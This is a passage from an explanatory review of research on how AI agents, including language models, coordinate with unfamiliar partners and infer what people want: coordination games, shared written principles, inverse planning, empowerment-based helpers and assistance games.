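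Familiar labels improved results in some games. In one version of Tiny Hanabi, the first player can signal their card by playing A with card 1 and C with card 2, or the reverse. Either code earns 10 points if the partner understands it. A third move, B, guarantees 8 points without a code. Zero-shot methods that ignore labels score 8 by playing B. Programs written by different language models averaged 9.53 because nearly all of them matched A with 1 and C with 2.

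In the original version of the game, only the reverse code earns 10 points every time. Some programs used it and others kept to alphabetical order, and the average score for different models was 6.48. A third game offered one lever with a slightly higher reward and another marked with a big red arrow. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six of its programs, while Gemini 3 Pro always chose the higher reward. Labels give strangers another way to coordinate, but strangers can also disagree about whether to follow them.

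Text agents did well in Hint-Guess, matching the average of 0.75 for pairs of people. Hayler and colleagues paired Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with one another in four scenarios and checked whether they gave the hint a person would be expected to give. They always did when the expected hint depended on an exact match, on similarity or on ruling out a card. When a scenario combined similarity with ruling out, they gave the expected hint in 94% of games, and Grok 4.1 Fast accounted for all the exceptions. Code agents did poorly, mostly because they fell back on alphabetical order or the positions of the cards.

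No people played in these tests, but the four models hinted to each other much as people do, so people would probably understand their hints.

### More capable models and more reasoning

Smaller models were sometimes better partners than larger ones. As Alice, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think usually removed the barrier, and as Bob, they usually left when they saw only the bulb. This is the best way to play with a stranger. Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a much larger model from the same family as Qwen3-14B, did far worse.

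Many models can use more or less text to reason before they answer. For GPT-5 mini, more reasoning lowered the average score in Cat and Dog from 3.23 to 0.86, because its reasoning more often ended in the mistaken assumption that the players shared a code. More reasoning had the opposite effect on newer and larger models. The table shows how often these models removed the barrier when playing as Alice.

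| Model | Low reasoning effort | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

GPT-5.6 Sol signalled in nearly all the other cases, whereas GPT-5.2, an older model from the same company, had removed the barrier about three-quarters of the time. One model's behaviour is therefore a poor guide to its successor's. The Gemini models changed in the opposite direction. Gemini 3 Pro had signalled, but in a later test Gemini 3.1 Pro scored exactly 5 in every game it played as Alice, which is possible only by removing the barrier.

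### A shared written principle

In zero-shot coordination, designers may share a general rule, which for language models can be a paragraph in the prompt. Hayler and colleagues call this a coordination-friendly definition. Under their first version, the agent must reject any action that depends on an arbitrary convention, such as a signal that could equally mean the opposite or a division of roles that could equally be reversed.

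The principle worked in every game of Cat and Dog. The researchers paired Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 in all 16 combinations, with five games each. Without the principle, they averaged about 3.3 points. With worked examples of good coordination from three other games, they averaged about 4.3, but that difference is too small to mean much with so few games. With the principle, every game ended with exactly 5 points.

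The next table shows average scores in all nine games for two text agents, each paired with its own copy.

| Game | Grok 4.1 Fast | Grok 4.1 Fast with the principle | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 with the principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | −0.75 | 5.00 | 4.50 | 5.00 |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions | 95.8 | 50.0 | 82.7 | 50.0 |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions, hidden signals | 82.0 | 49.6 | 77.0 | 49.9 |
| Tiny Hanabi, original | 7.38 | 8.22 | 8.92 | 7.64 |
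| Tiny Hanabi, two equal codes | 7.80 | 7.78 | 7.88 | 7.20 |
| Brittle Bridge | −149.7 | −15.9 | −13.0 | −13.7 |
| Narrow Tunnel | −5.6 | −5.9 | −8.9 | −8.4 |
| Matrix game | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Permuted Levers | 6.1 | 6.3 | 7.2 | 6.9 |

The drawback of the principle is clearest in Ad-Hoc Conventions. Two strangers who form a code as they play can expect 90 points over the ten rounds. Both models came reasonably close to that score without the principle, but with it they took the safe 5 points in every round and finished with 50. Level 1 off-belief agents have the same limitation because they never let a signal acquire a meaning during play.

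A team that avoids conventions does fail less often. Before the principle was introduced, 16% of GPT-5.2's games of Ad-Hoc Conventions ended below the safe total, and afterwards none did. Whether fewer failures justify losing 33 points a game depends on how bad a failure would be.

The principle had a different drawback in Brittle Bridge, where one player has to cross first and nothing in the game determines who. The principle made Grok 4.1 Fast more careful, which raised its average score because a collapse carries a 1,000-point penalty. But the share of its games that failed rose from 14% to 30%, as each copy waited for the other to cross first.

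For code agents, the principle improved play with different partners in only a few cases, and it interfered with useful shared labels. In the version of Tiny Hanabi with two equal codes, the average score for programs by different models fell from 9.53 to 7.10, below what the safe option gives. The game's rules give no reason to match A with 1, but almost every model did so. An instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions also rules out the ones that strangers happen to share.

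Hayler and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 write and revise principles, keeping those that worked best for Grok 4.1 Fast's programs in Cat and Dog and Brittle Bridge. The best-performing version advises agents to prefer actions that make sense under several ways the partner might plausibly interpret them. It is about a third as long as the first version and outperformed it when Grok 4.1 Fast played as a text agent. Pairs of programs written by different models improved modestly.

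### Hanabi with language models

Neither principle improved the scores of text agents in a reduced version of Hanabi with three colours, three ranks and one life. Most failures came from mismatched expectations. By convention, experienced players hint only at cards that will eventually be played. Often the model receiving a hint relied on this convention when its partner had not followed it. Both models may have been trained on text about how people play Hanabi, but that text could not show whether their partner was following the same advice.

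In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models in the full game, playing ten games for each team size from two to five. Teams normally consisted of copies of one model. The best models, including o3, Grok-3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged about 15 to 18 points when the prompt listed what each player could deduce about every card. Teams that lost their last life kept their points, so the averages would have been lower under the official rule. The researchers put experienced human players' scores at about 18 to 23.

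Part of the shortfall came from the models losing track of the cards, which leads to bad play whatever the partners or conventions. When they had to keep their own notes on what everyone knew, scores fell by about 3.7 points for o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.1 for Grok-3-mini and 1.2 for o3.

Ramesh and colleagues tested only one combination of models, teaming one copy of Grok-3-mini with one to four copies of o4-mini. Teams of Grok-3-mini alone averaged 14.9 points, teams of o4-mini alone averaged 11.3, and the mixed teams scored in between. This differs sharply from the results of Hu and colleagues, whose self-play agents' scores collapsed with unfamiliar partners. If the two models had relied on incompatible codes, the mixed teams should have scored lower than both kinds of single-model team. But one pairing is too little evidence to conclude that language models in general avoid incompatible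 codes, and the lenient scoring also reduces the penalty for misunderstandings.

The researchers improved a small model's Hanabi play through reinforcement learning, rewarding moves that a larger model had rated highly. The four-billion-parameter model's average Hanabi score rose by 7.5 points, to within about 3 points of o4-mini's. It also improved at a game in which ten copies must guess numbers that add up to a hidden total without seeing one another's guesses, winning 73% of games, up from 61%. The trained model was tested only with copies of itself, so the training may have made it a better partner only for itself.

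### Agreeing through open dialogue

In all these games, the players could communicate only through their moves. *The Collaboration Gap* describes a task in which models can say whatever they like. Two agents must find a route through a six-by-six maze. Each has a copy of the map with about half the squares hidden, and together the two copies show the whole maze. The agents can exchange up to 50 messages and must agree on each move before making it. Nobody tells them how to name the squares or who should lead.

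A third model, GPT-4.1, reads the conversation and extracts the agreed route. The score is

(a − b) / a

where a is the length of the shortest route from start to goal and b is the distance still left from the last valid position. A complete route scores 1, and wandering away from the goal gives a negative score.

The study covered 32 models from 2025 or earlier, including GPT-5, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3. Each also solved mazes alone, once with the full map and once with both partial maps. About half were nearly perfect with the full map, and about a third did noticeably worse with two partial maps. Almost all did worse still when they worked with a copy of themselves, although the pair had the same information as the single model. The drop was especially large for small models derived from larger ones, such as GPT-5-nano.

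In a typical failure, one copy of Grok-3 gave coordinates as row then column, and another copy read them as column then row. Neither detected the mismatch because the start, (1,1), and the goal, (5,5), are the same in both systems. One question could have cleared this up, but an agent won't ask unless it detects a possible misunderstanding.

Stronger models were better at preventing such mistakes. In its first message, o3 explained its coordinate system, stated where the start was and asked for the missing squares. GPT-4.1-mini explained only its symbols. When the two worked together, they averaged 0.77 if o3 wrote first and 0.62 if GPT-4.1-mini did. When GPT-4.1-mini wrote first, o3 partly copied its style and no longer tried to establish the whole map.

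The researchers therefore had o3 write only the opening message, then replaced it with the weaker model. That single message improved results considerably, even though o3 had seen only half the map and could not have given away the route. When o3 instead joined a conversation between two weak models, it helped less the longer they had been talking.

The first message to an AI system usually comes from a person and is often vague. A model that adapts to its partner's style might then fail to check what the person means. The maze experiments did not test this, because they involved only models.

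### Comparing models with people

Language models can agree with each other without agreeing with people. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) compared both kinds of agreement using questions from an earlier experiment with about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each question listed several options, such as five times of the week. In one version, participants scored if they chose the same option as an unknown partner. Other versions asked them to guess a partner's choice or just to pick an option.

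To measure agreement, the researchers calculated the chance that two randomly chosen players gave the same answer:

CI = Σ mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

Here n is the number of players and mⱼ is the number who chose option j. They multiplied this by the number of options, so random choices score about 1 and perfect agreement on a five-option question scores 5.

The main comparison used seven models: three versions of Llama with 70 billion parameters, two of Qwen with 72 billion, and GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B. Each model answered every question 90 times, with the options in three different orders. When asked to coordinate, the models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. More reasoning did not help the GPT-oss models. In their longer explanations, they often settled on the first option in the list, which is useless for coordinating when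 the order is random.

People in Nottingham overwhelmingly matched on "Saturday night" when the options were times of the week. With the ordinary prompt, the models split their answers between two options, but they chose Saturday night almost every time when the prompt described them and their partner as being from Nottingham. This new prompt raised scores on both sets of questions to human levels or above. Aharon and colleagues attribute the improvement to culture, but the new prompt also described the partner as a person instead of another language model, and either change could have produced it.

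Models can also score highly while choosing differently from people. Another question offered Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People trying to match a partner's choice mostly chose Florida. When a prompt told the models to pick the option that differed most from the rest, they nearly always chose Ontario, the only one outside the United States. The models scored 4.75 for guessing a partner's choice, compared with 2.77 for people, but a model that chose Ontario would have failed to match most of the people.

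The same researchers came closer to a test with people by pairing GPT-oss with the recorded choices of 93 students in a bargaining game. Two players see discs of different values and separately choose which of them should get each disc. If they choose the same player, that player gets the disc's value. Otherwise, both lose a fifth of it. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-oss-20B averaged 28.5 points and its human partners 18.8. GPT-oss-120B also averaged 28.5, but its partners averaged 32.0. The larger model was a much better partner, but its own score would not have shown the improvement. Higher reasoning effort again made little difference.

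The students had made their choices before any model was involved, so they could not adapt to it or ask it anything. In the crossing experiment by Yang and colleagues, people played live against networks that copied a language model. The best instructions for that model included which player should usually go first, which is nearly the opposite of telling a model to avoid any division of roles that could be reversed. Two players who both followed that instruction at a crossing might each wait for the other, as the copies of Grok 4.1 Fast did at the bridge, whereas people already have an idea of who should go.

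## Inferring what the partner wants

Two players at a crossing each know that the other wants to get across, but a helper in somebody's home may not know whether the person is setting the table or clearing it. The helper can compare hypotheses about the person's goal, just as an agent that sorts partners into types compares hypotheses about a partner's type.

### Inverse planning

A planner starts from a goal and works out which actions would achieve it. Inverse planning starts from the actions and works out which goal would explain them. If a person has taken the actions a₁ to aₙ, the probability that their goal is g is

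P(g | a₁, …, aₙ) ∝ P(g) × P(a₁, …, aₙ | g)

P(g) is the prior probability of the goal, and the other factor is the probability that someone pursuing g would act this way. In *MindZero*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) apply this rule to household assistance and credit the approach to earlier work, including a 2009 paper by Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum. Unlike a type, a goal does not specify how likely each action is, so the helper must also assume something about how people with a given goal behave.

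If the helper assumes that people always take the best action, a single detour will rule out the true goal. A common alternative is to assume that people are noisily rational, also known as Boltzmann-rational. They usually choose good actions, and a mistake is less likely the more it costs:

P(a | s, g) = exp(β Q(s, a, g)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, b, g))

Q(s, a, g) is the total reward that a person with goal g can expect after taking action a in situation s. The sum covers every available action b. β measures how reliably the person picks the better action. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the best action.

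Suppose a person stands between two cupboards, with plates on the left and glasses on the right, and loses 2 points for the time wasted if they set off the wrong way. The helper considers both goals equally likely. If the person steps left, the probability that they want plates is 1 / (1 + exp(−2β)), which is 55% at β = 0.1, 88% at β = 1 and 99.995% at β = 5. The helper cannot tell from this step which value of β is right. Choices alone cannot fully determine β, because the formula depends only on β multiplied by Q. A person who cares twice as much about lost time but has half the β would behave in exactly the same way.

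In 2023, Puig and colleagues described a household robot that drops a candidate goal after one unexpected action. It allows for imperfect people by limiting how far ahead its planner searches. To recover from mistakes, it draws 20 new candidate goals from a neural network every 15 steps, or sooner if no candidates remain.

### Tea or coffee

Inverse planning becomes harder when an action is a signal. Suppose a person wants a helper to bring either tea or coffee, with equal probability, and points at the tea. Most people who point mean "bring this", but some mean "I have this, bring the other". The helper gives these two conventions probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, which makes four possibilities:

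| The person wants | Pointing means | The person points at | Prior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | "Bring this" | Tea | 0.4 |
| Tea | "I have this, bring the other" | Coffee | 0.1 |
| Coffee | "Bring this" | Coffee | 0.4 |
| Coffee | "I have this, bring the other" | Tea | 0.1 |

Only the first and last rows fit what the helper saw, so the probability that the person wants tea is

0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8

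This 0.8 is exactly the prior probability of "bring this". The helper has learned nothing about the convention, so its belief about the goal depends entirely on its prior belief about pointing. If the person points at the tea again, more insistently, the probability is still 0.8, because both remaining possibilities predict the same gesture.

An action with a direct effect can settle both what the person wants and what their pointing means. If the person points at the tea, then gives up on the helper and makes it themselves, they evidently wanted tea, assuming that somebody who wanted coffee would not have made it. The helper also learns that pointing means "bring this", and can use that the next time the person points at the coffee.

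Knowing more about the person's goals would also help. If the helper considers both goals equally likely, it could watch the person point every morning for a month without learning the convention, because both conventions predict that the person will point at the tea on half the mornings. But if it knows that this person wants tea on 90% of mornings, seeing them point at the tea three mornings in a row raises the odds in favour of "bring this" from 4:1 to 2,916:1 (4 × 9³ = 2,916).

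### Partners with goals of their own

Most research on ad hoc teamwork assumes that the partner wants what the agent wants. Taylor-Davies and colleagues dropped this assumption in their 2026 study. Each of their agents earns rewards for some goals and nothing for others, and some goals require two agents. A goal is worth pursuing if it rewards the agent and the agent can either achieve it alone or expect its teammate to want it too.

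In the simpler of the two games, two agents move around a grid. An agent scores 1 point at a corner it values, but only if both agents go there. An agent that goes to the centre alone scores 0.2. An agent whose teammate values none of the same corners should therefore go to the centre. In the other game, the agents collect apples, oranges and plums, some of which take two agents to pick up.

GRILL learns two skills separately. It learns how to reach a goal by imitating recorded agents, since everyone picks apples the same way, and it learns which goal to choose by reinforcement learning. In the fruit game, over 90% of the goals it pursued were worthwhile, and it earned more than three other learning methods, though it still missed some chances to cooperate. In the corner game, agents trained with every method often went to a corner when the teammate had no reason to follow, and a standard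 reinforcement learning agent chose the correct tile less than 30% of the time.

Besides watching its teammate's behaviour, each agent could see a noisy cue to the teammate's goals. Taylor-Davies and colleagues also tested a version of GRILL that learned to predict the teammate's actions. In the fruit game, this helped most when the agents had no other evidence of what their teammate wanted. It raised the average return by 142.6% when there was no cue, by 95.2% when the cue was very noisy, and by only 5.5% when it was fairly clear.

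The teammate was always a program whose goals came from a short list. The agent also had its own goals, so it could do well by ignoring a teammate with different ones. An assistant can't do well by ignoring the person, because its only task is to help with what they want.

### Helpers in simulated homes

*Watch-And-Help* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2020) sets up a test in two stages. A helper, Bob, first watches Alice complete a chore in one apartment, such as putting two plates and a wine glass on the dinner table. He then has to help her do the same chore in another apartment as quickly as possible.

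Bob, the helper, inferred Alice's goal using a neural network trained on 1,011 labelled tasks, without inverse planning. On new goals of a familiar kind, 85% of the items the network predicted were correct, and it identified 96% of the items in Alice's goal. When a goal combined two chores, such as putting away groceries and washing dishes, these figures fell to 68% and 64%. The best helper then made Alice 21% faster on average, but she finished within the time limit in 88.6% of tasks, compared with 95.4% when she worked alone.

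A helper that pursued a random goal often undid Alice's work, and their goals conflicted in 40% of the tasks. It did less harm when paired with people, who noticed the conflict and finished other parts of the chore first, whereas the simulated Alice kept competing with it. Puig and colleagues suggested that a helper should treat a partner's corrections as evidence that it has the wrong goal, as the Minecraft assistant does when the person breaks an extra block.

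Their 2023 test removed the demonstration, so the helper had to infer the goal while helping. It chose what to do next by weighing the time it could save against the risk of being wrong. Leaving out a penalty for disturbing the home, the value of a step is

p × max(T_person − T_helper, 0) − T_helper

where p is the probability that the step is needed, and the two times are how long the person and the helper would take to do it. Suppose the person would need 30 moves to put a plate on the dining table and the helper 12, but there is only a 50% chance that the plate belongs there. The value is 0.5 × 18 − 12 = −3, so the helper should not do it. If it could instead bring the plate to the person in 10 moves, saving them 25, and they certainly need a plate, the value would be 15 − 10 = 5. The robot that handed over plates without choosing a table was following this kind of calculation.

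MindZero trains a language model to infer goals without any labelled examples. The model watches a person's actions and lists several possible goals mᵢ with probabilities qᵢ. Its reward is

Σ qᵢ log[P(actions | mᵢ) P(mᵢ)] − Σ qᵢ log qᵢ

The first sum rewards putting probability on plausible goals that explain the actions, and the second rewards spreading it over several goals. For any list of goals, the reward is highest when the probabilities follow Bayes' rule. In simulated homes, a four-billion-parameter model trained this way made the partner 19.1% faster, compared with 2.3% before training. Without the second sum, the gain was only 5.2%, because the model put nearly all the probability on one goal too early.

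People completed the same kind of task 19.7% faster with this model and 23.4% faster with Gemini-3-Flash, a much larger model. The difference between the two models was not statistically significant. But the training depends on an assumption about how people behave. In the household tasks, another language model estimated how likely each action was under each goal. If that model misjudged people, MindZero would learn the same mistake, and the training had no labelled goals to correct it.

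Some helpers consider more than the person's movements. In *Smart Help* (2024), a helper must infer both the goal and the abilities of a simulated person, who may be unable to reach a high shelf or lift a heavy object. *GOMA* (2024) describes a helper that can also exchange messages with the person.

Language-guided inverse planning, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues presented in 2024, treats what a person says as further evidence. If u is an instruction and a stands for the person's actions, then

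P(g | a, u) ∝ P(g) × P(a | g) × P(u | a, g)

If a person holding two forks says "Get the plates", they haven't specified how many plates, but the forks suggest two. Zhang and colleagues list this work among methods that need strong assumptions about human behaviour, heavy computation, or both. The extra factor, which describes how a person with each goal would speak, is itself such an assumption.

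In *Generic-to-Specific Reasoning and Learning for Scalable Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Dodampegama and Sridharan (2025) told all the agents in the VirtualHome household simulator the current task, so the experiment did not test whether the helper could infer it. The helper predicted its teammate's actions and used a language model to guess the next task, so that it could fetch things for lunch while making breakfast. The team needed about 1.1 times as many steps without the action predictions, 1.3 times as many without the guesses about the next task, and 1.4 times as many without either.

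All these studies ran at least some of their tests with a program in place of the person. The table shows which ones also reported tests with people.

| Study | What the helper had to infer | Tests with people |
|---|---|---|
| Puig and colleagues, 2020 | The goal, from an earlier demonstration | 12 people, 90 trials |
| Puig and colleagues, 2023 | The goal, while helping | 10 people, 40 trials, some without a helper |
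| *GOMA* | The goal, while helping and exchanging messages | 12 people, five trials each |
| Dodampegama and Sridharan | The teammate's actions and the next task | None |
| Zhang and colleagues | The goal, while helping | 12 people, four tasks each |

In the experiments by Puig, Zhang and their colleagues, small groups of participants carried out chores that the researchers had chosen from the same families the helpers had trained on. Most of the participants' actions, such as moving a fork to the table, had direct effects. The results show that a helper can save people time by interpreting such actions, but they provide little evidence about helping a person who points.

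### Helping without guessing the goal

A helper could avoid the tea problem by bringing both drinks. More generally, it could try to keep as many options as possible open to the person, whatever they want. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, did this by rewarding a helper for increasing the person's empowerment, a measure of how much their actions can affect what happens:

E(s) = max I(A; S)

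A is a sequence of the person's actions starting from situation s, and S is the situation they lead to. I is mutual information, which measures how much an observer would learn about S from knowing A, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions. If each action has only one possible outcome, the empowerment E is the base-2 logarithm of the number of situations the person can reach. A person shut in by boxes can reach only one place, so their empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. If the helper moves a box and the person can then reach eight places, it rises to log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

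Du and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated person in a grid, trapped by boxes that only the helper could move. They compared their helper with others that tried to infer which space the person wanted to reach. The table shows how often the person reached that space, with the average number of steps in successful trials in brackets.

| Helper | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
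|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100% (4.10) | 100% (1.91) |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.30) |
| Infers the goal, with every space as a candidate | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.80) |

Goal inference was faster when the list of goals was short and contained the right one. Otherwise, the helper sometimes put a box on the space the person wanted to reach. The person then waited next to the box, which gave the helper no new evidence, so neither moved again. A helper with a better model of people might have treated the waiting as evidence. The empowerment helper did not need to interpret the waiting, because moving the box away gave the person more options.

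The researchers then recruited 20 people to play Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. A copilot program could change the player's commands but could not see the flags. Each person played 50 games with an ordinary copilot and 50 with one that also received a small bonus for empowerment. Because exact empowerment takes too long to calculate, the program simulated ten random continuations from each position and measured how widely their endpoints varied. Players landed successfully in 17% of games with the ordinary copilot and 33% with the empowerment copilot (p < 0.0001). The empowerment copilot helped mainly by keeping the craft slow and stable.

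This is direct evidence that the bonus can help people, but the copilot also earned a reward in training for landing at the right place, even though it could not see where that was. When the researchers made the empowerment bonus too large, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, because a landed craft has few options left.

### Learning which actions make a difference

Myers and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, developed a version for larger problems. Instead of considering everything a person could do, it measures the effect of what they actually do. A neural network learns to predict future situations with and without knowing the person's latest action a, and the helper's reward is an estimate of

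log [P(s⁺ | s, a) / P(s⁺ | s)]

where s⁺ is a future situation. Suppose a person is equally likely to press either of two lift buttons. If the lift goes where they ask, the ratio is 1 / 0.5, and the reward is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If the lift ignores the buttons, the action predicts nothing and the reward is zero.

Myers and colleagues proved that, over a long enough horizon, high empowerment guarantees the person a certain minimum average reward. The proof assumes that the person is noisily rational, that they could eventually reach any situation, and that their possible goals are spread evenly over all situations. Because the average is taken over all those goals, a person with a particular goal could still receive less than that minimum.

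In Overcooked, the helper played with a clone of human players. It averaged 91 points in the Cramped Room layout, compared with 69 for a helper that moved at random and 39 for one that tried to infer the reward. In Coordination Ring, it scored 8.4, against about 6 for the other two. In one example, the clone put an onion in an empty pot, and the helper added another to the same pot, although a second pot was nearly full. This may have delayed the next soup, but it built on what the partner had started, which the agents tested by Biswas and colleagues seldom did.

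No people took part in these experiments. The helper also has to observe its partner's actions and learn by trial and error, so it would probably need a simulated partner for most of its training. It would then face the usual problem of ad hoc teamwork when it met a person who behaved differently from that simulation.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies a similar objective to a coding assistant, without requiring it to infer what the programmer intends. In a user study, programmers preferred this assistant to a baseline.

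### When more options do not help

Many goals require giving up options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who decide to have a child and then have fewer choices of where to go on vacation. An assistant that maximised their options would work against them. Building a house in Minecraft raises a similar difficulty. An assistant could bring materials and clear the ground without knowing the plan, but someone eventually has to choose where the walls go, which rules out other layouts.

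A helper based on empowerment may do no harm and still not help much. Puig and colleagues included one in their 2023 household test. It chose the step that was useful for the largest number of possible goals, but it saved the simulated person little time. This helper was a simplified version, so the result does not rule out better ones, but it suggests that in a home with hundreds of possible goals, few steps are useful for most of them.

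Du and colleagues propose combining the two approaches. A helper could act on the person's goal when it is confident what that goal is, and keep the person's options open when it is not. The robot that hands over a plate while unsure which table to set already does something like this.

Giving one person more options can also leave someone else with fewer. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained helpers to empower one simulated person in a grid while a second simulated person pursued their own goals. They compared each trained helper with a reference helper, such as one that acted at random. Depending on the conditions, the second person was less empowered with the trained helper in 27% to 96% of the generated grids. An office assistant could do the same by reserving every good meeting room for one manager.

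*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes combining the power of everyone affected into a single measure that accounts for how fairly power is distributed among people and over time. A helper that used this measure would not have to infer what a person wants, such as tea or coffee, but it would still need a model of how people behave, including what they expect one another to do.

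## Assistance games and the human behaviour they assume

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a helper that shares a person's goal without knowing what the goal is. Laidlaw and colleagues trace the idea to two papers. Fern and colleagues (2014) modelled the person as part of the helper's environment, with a goal hidden from the helper. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) made the person a second player, who can choose actions partly to inform the helper.

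Their starting point was inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes someone's behaviour and infers which rewards would explain it. They saw two problems with using this method for a household robot. A robot that adopted the rewards it inferred would try to get coffee for itself, when it should try to get coffee for the person. The method also assumes that people act as efficiently as they would alone, but making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone to make it. A good teacher would also show the robot where the spare coffee is and what to do if the pot stays on the hotplate too long.

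The game has a set of situations, a set of actions for each player, and probabilities for what happens next. It also has a set Θ of possible reward parameters. A parameter θ can stand for anything that defines the goal, such as a recipe or the plan of a house. At the start, chance picks a situation and a value of θ. Both players know how likely each value was, but only the human sees which one came up. At each step, both players choose an action and see what the other chose. Their shared return is

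J(π_H, π_R) = E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, bₜ; θ)]

where π_H and π_R are the policies of the human and the robot, and aₜ and bₜ are their actions in situation sₜ. The reward R is the same for both. The human's policy can depend on θ, while the robot's can depend only on the situations and actions it has seen.

### When the human's behaviour is fixed

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) gives a cooking example. A person wants either a sandwich (two units of bread and one of meat) or tomato soup (one of bread, one of meat and two of tomato). At each step, the person and the robot can each add one unit of an ingredient or add nothing, and they score 1 point if they make the meal the person wants.

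Suppose the person decides what to add by looking only at the recipe and the ingredients already prepared. The robot can then treat the person as part of its environment and faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which a single agent has to act without seeing everything that matters. Here, the recipe is hidden. If the person adds a tomato, the robot can conclude that they want soup. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, Shah and colleagues showed in 2020 that the robot can find its best response to any fixed human policy by solving a POMDP.

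If the person takes the robot's conclusions into account, they might add a tomato early because they expect the robot to infer that they want soup. Each player's actions then depend on what they expect the other to do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues handle this by imagining a coordinator who instructs both players before the human learns the goal. One instruction might be "add bread if you want a sandwich and a tomato if you want soup". This turns the game into a POMDP again, but with many more choices. If each player has four actions and there are two recipes, the coordinator has 4² × 4 = 64 options at every step. With ten recipes, it has 4¹⁰ × 4, or about 4.2 million.

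Malik and colleagues found a way to shorten the search. The human knows everything relevant, so a program can calculate the human's best action for each recipe, given any plan the robot might follow. The program then has to search only over the robot's four actions. The method also works for people who make mistakes, provided that the designer knows how an action's value affects the chance that they will choose it.

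### The agreement behind an optimal pair

In both cases, the designer has to decide what the human's actions mean before the game begins. The quality of a best response to a fixed human policy depends on how well the designer has modelled that policy, and an optimal pair of policies is optimal only if the person follows their part of it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the optimal pair as the best the human and robot can do if they coordinate perfectly before the human sees the goal. They acknowledge that programming both players this way is infeasible in reality, and leave the coordination problem to future work.

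*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) gives a simple example in which a person presses a blue or a red button to make a robot pick up a blue or a red object. Most people would expect the blue button to mean the blue object, but the opposite code works just as well if the person and the robot both use it. Each code therefore belongs to an optimal pair of policies. If the person follows one code and the robot the other, the robot picks up the wrong object every time.

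Cat and Dog has the same structure. If Alice could not remove the barrier, it would be an assistance game in which she plays the human and the animal is the reward parameter. Bob shares her reward and so has good reason to learn which animal she saw, but he still does not know what the light means.

The designer could treat the convention as another hidden fact, as in the tea and coffee example. But the signals may never reveal which convention the person is using, so the robot would still depend on its prior beliefs about conventions. Assistance games therefore still include the problem of ad hoc teamwork.

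### Why people have a reason to teach

Researchers have studied in particular detail how people in assistance games choose actions to teach the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a game about office supplies. A person makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. A robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ, and only the person knows θ.

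Suppose θ is 0.49, so staples are worth slightly more. Working alone, the person would make two staples, worth 1.02 points. The robot would conclude that they prefer staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9 points. If the person makes one of each instead, they earn 1 point, which is 0.02 less, but the robot concludes that they value the two about equally. It then makes 50 of each, worth 50 points, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

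The researchers also simulated a person steering a robot around a grid to show it which areas were valuable. An expert who ignored the robot's need to learn went straight to the best area and stayed there. A teacher also visited the other good area, and the robot then learned a more accurate picture of the rewards. Across 500 randomly chosen sets of rewards, robots did better after the teacher's demonstrations than after the expert's.

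Teaching worked best when the robot expected the person to be fairly reliable but not perfect. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration. If it expects perfect behaviour, many different rewards would lead to the same path, so the teacher cannot show the robot which reward is right.

### When the robot expects teaching

In these examples, the robot assumes that the person is simply doing the task. Researchers call this a literal robot. A pragmatic robot assumes that the person is choosing actions to inform it, and can therefore learn from the actions the person does not take.

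Fisac and colleagues show this in a simulated kitchen, where a person wants soup but the robot initially believes they want salad. Only the salad needs spinach, and at one point the person waits instead of preparing any. A pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have prepared spinach to make that clear, so the person probably wants soup. A literal robot assumes that the person acts as if the robot already knew which recipe they wanted, and it fails to correct its mistake even though the person does exactly the same things.

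The researchers then compared two person-robot pairs with four possible recipes. In the first pair, the person ignored the robot's need to learn and the robot was literal. In the second, the person taught and the robot was pragmatic. The table shows how often each pair made the right meal. As before, β measures how reliably the person chooses the better action.

| Person's reliability | No teaching, literal robot | Teaching, pragmatic robot |
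|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfect | 71% | 100% |

The gains are large, but the simulated people behaved exactly as the robot expected. The model also assumes that the person can work out the robot's current beliefs. Both players changed between the two columns, so the table does not show the effect of changing only one.

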